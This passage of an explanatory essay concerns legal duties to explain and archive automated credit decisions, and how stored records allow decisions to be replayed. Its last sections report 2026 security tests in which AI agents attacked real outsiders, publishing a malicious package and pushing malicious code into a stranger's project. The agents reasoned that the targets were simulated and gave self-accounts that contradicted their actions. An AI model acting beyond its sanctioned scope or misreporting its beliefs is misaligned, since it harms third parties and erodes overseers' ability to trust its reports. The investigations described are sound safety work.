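The lender could name credit history as the main reason under the first method and card balances under the second, and comply either way. The main reason depends on the choice of baseline, and the commentary accepts two. For a scorecard, the shortfalls equal the marginal Shapley values for the same comparison group, with the sign reversed. SHAP therefore naturally extends a practice that the CFPB already accepts.

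The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. A lender can easily check this for a scorecard, but not for a model like D × H, in which debts have no points of their own. The lender would first have to use SHAP or another method to divide the score between the factors, so the approved methods can't serve as an independent test of SHAP. A lender with such a model must still meet the general accuracy requirement and defend its choice of method on that ground.

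Some refusals aren't based on the score. If a lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Software that explains the model's score would give the wrong reasons in both cases, even if its attributions were perfect.

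The rules on storage require less. The CFPB's *Record retention* rule requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, along with any other recorded information used to evaluate them and any written notice and statement of reasons. For business credit, the period is generally 12 months. A lender that knows it is under investigation or has received notice of a lawsuit must keep the material until the case ends.

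Under the rule, a lender that decides by computer can keep the information it entered into the system instead of the whole application. That preserves the inputs, which a later reader would need, but the rule doesn't mention model versions, baselines or software settings. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the Act, but by the fourth year the lender might have lawfully destroyed both the application and the statement of reasons.

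### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB once addressed AI directly. In a 2022 circular, as Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises it, the agency told lenders that the notice requirements still applied when they used complex algorithms, including machine learning. It warned in a footnote that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In another circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to rely on the standard reasons in sample forms if those didn't reflect the real ones.

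The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in force and still require reasons to be specific and accurate. A lender therefore can't use its model's complexity as an excuse, but there is no current federal guidance on how to check a SHAP explanation.

Lawyers disagree about how much the circulars still matter. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself instead of the withdrawn interpretations. It adds that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted some of the CFPB's positions. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), which supports consumers' lawyers, explains how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Since the circular on complex models largely restated the regulation,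 its withdrawal probably changes enforcement more than lenders' duties.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the rules on refusal notices. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the main change removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group disproportionately. Since 21 July, the regulation has covered only discrimination in how lenders treat people. The filed reasons may therefore matter more. Under the commentary, different treatment is unlawful if the lender's stated reason is a pretext for discrimination, and an applicant can hardly show pretext without evidence of what the model relied on.

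### Colorado's new disclosure law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further than federal law by giving people a way to find out which version of a model assessed them. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about loans, jobs, housing and insurance. Within 30 days of deciding against someone, the organisation must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also offer a simple way to request the system's name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of personal data used.

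For at least three years after the decision, the organisation must keep the records needed to show that it complied. These may include version identifiers and logs of changes. The organisation can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. Unlike the CJEU's ruling, the law's disclosure section doesn't require it to show those secrets to a court or regulator to decide whether the person can have access. A lender's federal refusal notice is enough only if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

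The law leaves the details to the state's attorney general. Draft rules published in August 2026 would have required organisations to state the specific principal reasons for an unfavourable outcome, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, concluded that employers could not use a tool if its supplier could not give the principal reasons for individual results. The state had adopted its rules by 2 December, and they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

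### Whether a list of top SHAP features is enough

None of these laws requires a causal account of what happened inside the model. The strongest argument otherwise is the CJEU's reference to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved". But the court also rejected detailed descriptions of every step and suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. A bank can do that by changing the inputs and running the model again, without looking inside it.

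A notice that lists the top SHAP features could satisfy Regulation B if the factors are specific and the list is accurate. The lender should use the marginal version of SHAP, not the conditional one, because it is allowed to disclose only factors it scored. It must also account for variation between runs, since a lender that filed just one of Alice's five lists would have little basis for claiming it included every principal reason. Interactions between features can also keep a principal reason off the list, as in the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues.

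The same notice would probably not satisfy the GDPR by itself. Applicants would learn which of their data mattered, but not how the bank turned the data into a refusal or what would have changed the result. Adding the limit and a few tested changes would bring the notice much closer to what the CJEU described. SHAP describes how a model responds to altered inputs, which the court's own suggestion also relies on. A stricter reader could still object, with some force, that this does not describe the principles the model "actually applied". Article 86 of the AI Act would also require an account of the system's role in the decision, and Colorado's law would require a way to request the version number.

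| Law | Who explains to whom | Required explanation | What must be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller to the person, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied | No minimum period |
| EU AI Act | Deployer to the person, on request | System's role and main elements of the decision | Technical documentation for 10 years, logs for at least 6 months (from December 2027 for lending) |
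| Regulation B | Lender to the applicant, after a refusal | Specific principal reasons | Inputs, notice and reasons for 25 months |
| Colorado | Organisation to the person, within 30 days | Decision and system's role, with version number on request | Records of compliance for at least 3 years (from January 2027) |

None of these laws expressly requires a bank to keep a working copy of the model that made the decision, even though the bank would need one to defend a disputed explanation.

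## Storing and replaying a decision

If a bank stores the model and the application with its explanation of a decision, a later reader can replay the decision, which means running the stored model again on the stored input, either unchanged or with one thing altered. The bank therefore doesn't have to guess in 2026 what a court will ask in 2029.

### What belongs in the archive

The table lists what a reader would need and why.

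| Item | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A retrained model can give the same score for different reasons |
| Exact input | Rounding an income can move it across a threshold in a decision tree |
| Preprocessing | The same form can turn into different numbers |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | Models and explanation tools may both draw random numbers |
| Software and hardware | A new library or processor can change the arithmetic |
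| Baseline data | Nobody can recompute an attribution without them |
| Retrieved documents | A language model may have read a policy page that has since changed |
| Tool calls and their results | A credit agency's records in 2029 will differ from those of 2026 |
| Human actions | A loan officer may have corrected the data or overruled the model |

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose an applicant leaves "length of employment" blank and a bank's software fills in the training-data average, 6.2 years. If the bank later updates the average to 5.8, running the stored form through the stored model will no longer produce the original score. The bank should therefore keep both the form and the numbers that went into the model.

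Replaying a decision unchanged is a good first check, but a matching score doesn't prove that the model is the right one. The bank should also record a hash of the model file with each decision. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code.

Storing most credit models costs little, because a bank needs only one copy of each version, however many decisions that version made. Large language models take up far more space, and a bank that rents one from a supplier can't store it, so it would need a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the version available. Banks also have to reconcile the archive with their duty to delete personal data they no longer need.

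### Why a language model can give two answers to one input

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A bank can set the model to always pick the most probable token, but the output may still vary.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a processor keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests the server is handling together in a batch. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The difference is usually tiny, but if "refuse" and "approve" have almost equal scores, it can change which word the model writes, and every later token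 is then based on a different text.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

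The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected how the processor split its sums, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a test on a smaller model. A bank has to use them when it makes the original decision, because a replay that uses them in 2029 may not match an answer that the ordinary software gave in 2026. The method also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of processor.

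Storing the probability of the deciding word takes fewer resources. Suppose the stored probability of "refuse" is 97%. A later reader can run the model over the stored text, without generating anything new, and check that the probability is still about 97%. If the stored probability were 50.3%, the reader would know that rounding might have decided the case.

### Which statements a replay can check

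For the applicant with D = 2 and H = 3 in the loan model D × H, the bank could file this statement: "With two searches instead of three, and everything else unchanged, the score would have been 4 and the bank's rule would have approved the loan." Anyone with the stored model and rule can check this by running them once. Unlike an attribution, the statement needs no baseline and doesn't average over the orders in which features could be added.

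Such a statement must specify what changes. "With a higher income, the loan would have been granted" is ambiguous for model 1 (2u + 0.1v, with a limit of −1.5), because u and v both measure income. For the applicant with u = v = −1, raising u to −0.5 gives a score of −1.1, which is approved, but raising v to −0.5 gives −2.05, which is refused. A real pay rise would probably change both, but we can't tell from the archive by how much.

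If a loan officer reviewed the case, a replay can show what the model would have recommended, but it can't reproduce the officer's judgment. It also can't show that the limit was fair or that the applicant would have repaid. If any one of several changes would have reversed the refusal, a replay can't establish that one of them was "the" reason.

If the model chooses words at random, the bank can only record how often it gives each answer. Suppose the bank replays an application 100 times and gets 90 refusals, then changes the postcode and gets 40 in another 100. The postcode clearly affects the model's answer, but this doesn't prove that the applicant would have been accepted on the day with a different postcode. Reusing the original seed doesn't settle this, because the new postcode changes the probabilities, so the same random numbers may select different words from the first token on.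 Even if all 300 altered replays end in refusal, the true approval rate could still be about 1%.

Replays also give the bank less control over the explanation, because an applicant's lawyer with access to the archive can test a change that the bank left out.

### Models that people can read

The bank could also use a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard, a short decision tree or a sum of separate curves for each feature. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and that the loss of accuracy is often small or absent. With a scorecard, the bank can file the whole calculation. A later reader can then see how the model produced the decision, which attributions can't show, and can choose a different applicant for comparison.

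Retraining can change the reasons for a decision even when the model is readable. Models 1 and 2 are both fully readable, but one relies almost entirely on the form and the other on bank statements. Small decision trees have a similar problem, since training on a slightly different sample can change the first split and everything below it.

Readability does make the change obvious, since anyone comparing the two formulas would see that the weights of u and v had swapped, whereas a bank with an opaque model would have to look for the change. Readability also makes the change easier to prevent. The bank could drop one measure of income, or use ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights and so tends to share weight between near copies. Equal weights of 1.05 would give the applicant the same −2.1. Unlike averaging the attributions of several models, this would change the model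 itself, so the two equal reasons would be true of the model that made the decision.

A readable formula doesn't help much if its inputs are opaque. If a scorecard includes an item called "risk index from supplier", someone still has to ask the supplier how the index was calculated. A bank that wants software to read letters and contracts will probably need a language model for at least part of the work.

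### Records of what an agent did

AI agents make many decisions in one run as they search, call tools and read the results. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a chronological log of a system's technical history, such as its training, tests and deployment, and of human acts such as approvals and waivers. The log is append-only, so people can add entries but can't quietly change old ones.

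One common way to achieve this is to compute each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the bank rewrites the fifth entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The bank could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. The outsider can use that hash to check that nobody has altered the earlier entries since, but not that the entries were true or that the bank logged everything.

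Whether a log is sufficient depends on the question it has to answer. A list of tool calls may be enough to show that an agent consulted a credit agency, but replaying the agent's next step also requires the agency's answer. The bank can find such gaps by giving a second team only the archive and asking it to reproduce a random sample of recent decisions. If it tests 100 decisions and all 100 replays succeed, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of its records could not be replayed.

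*From Features to Actions* (2026) compares feature attributions with execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. On ordinary classification tasks, attributions gave fairly stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but they couldn't reliably show where an agent's run had gone wrong. Checking the traces against a fixed list of faults could reliably show this. Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely to contain a mistake in keeping track of the current situation. This pattern across runs doesn't prove that such a mistake caused any particular failure. Testing that would require correcting the mistake in the stored trace and letting the agent continue.

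### The inquiries into the 2026 security tests

During security tests disclosed in the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside people and organisations. Investigators used stored transcripts to work out why. In the two most serious cases, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It published a malicious software package in one and tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project in the other.

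In both tests, the agent's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In the first, run for Anthropic, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access.

Anthropic gave its first account on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described three incidents, including the one involving the package, as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation.

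AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, named motivated reasoning and recklessness as suspected problems and left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real.

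In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had used four methods, which support different kinds of statements.

In the run with the malicious package, the model's text clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed each tool result, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The model could therefore interpret most of the evidence correctly, but something in the context of the run changed its interpretation. The comparison doesn't show whether the text was a sincere mistake.

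**Asking the model.** Anthropic also paused the stored transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had settled on publishing the package, but in nearly none by the time it published. The answers also depended on how the question was put. Acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. When they asked the model why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it took back the admission in 56% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the contradictory answers could not all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. A bank that asks its model in 2029 why it refused a loan in 2026 would have the same problem.

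**Replaying edited transcripts** tested the July explanation most directly. If the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic inserted such evidence into the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, much as before.

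The model did act differently when it was certain that the target was real, but not when it only strongly suspected this. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route to publishing the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The July explanation was therefore incomplete rather than simply false.

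Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activations in short text. In 44 of the 234 actions for which the model's own text called the environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For a claim about what caused an action, the edited replays seem to deserve more weight, because researchers change one thing and observe the effect. Their weakness is that each replay starts partway through a run. In one experiment, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seemed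 to make it more likely to continue, and a replay that starts after those actions is subject to the same influence.

#### Two other runs

In one of the three incidents, another model, internal to Anthropic, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never stopped when the company name was fictitious. Recognising the company therefore made stopping possible but unlikely, and the original outcome may have been lucky. A record saying only that "the model stopped because it realised the target was real" would have made this behaviour seem more dependable than it was.

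Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model described the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Anthropic tested both parts of this account by adding different information to the transcript.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
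| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real barely changed how likely the model was to proceed, but evidence that access was forbidden made it much less likely to. This fits the model's own account more closely than was the case in the Mythos 5 replays. Even so, the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays. A record could therefore accurately state that the model was much less likely to proceed when told it had no permission, but not that it checked and concluded that it had permission.

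#### AISI's replays in October

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's own case. Long runs contain more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person and outside the scope of the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and separately asked the model about the maintainer.

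With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. As with Opus 4.7, prohibiting the attack had much more effect than adding facts about the target. AISI had noted in August that nobody had specifically told the agent to avoid deceiving people.

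These replays show that, from this point in the run, the model would still attack even with the information in the clarifications. They also show that its answers to questions were a poor guide to its actions. The samples are small, though, so 25 out of 25 is compatible with a model that would stop up to 11% of the time, and three out of 25 with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

The replays also differed from the original run. The original summary had called real people "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in every experiment, including those without clarifications. The attacks continued anyway, so the model didn't need those words to keep attacking, but the experiments can't show how much they contributed the first time. The researchers also couldn't restore the internet to its July state or risk another attack, so a language model, Claude Opus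 5, invented the tool results, using the original transcripts where it could. The same model judged whether each run counted as an attack.

The researchers think Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they had no details of the training.

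To see whether the behaviour occurred more generally, they also built 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. These simulations help predict what a model might do, but they can't explain the decision in July. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct much more often.

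#### What the stored material made possible

The investigators could not have done this with only a filed explanation. They needed the model versions, the instructions, the tool results and the full reasoning, and they had to run the models with the same safety filters switched off. Some systems store only a summary of the reasoning, written by a second model. In AISI's replays, between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the model writing the summaries. If so, an archive with only the summaries could have contained objections the agent never made.

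Investigators also have to find the right records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in that set in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic has published the full transcript of the run with the malicious package, so anyone can check its interpretation of what the model wrote, but repeating the replays requires access to Mythos 5.
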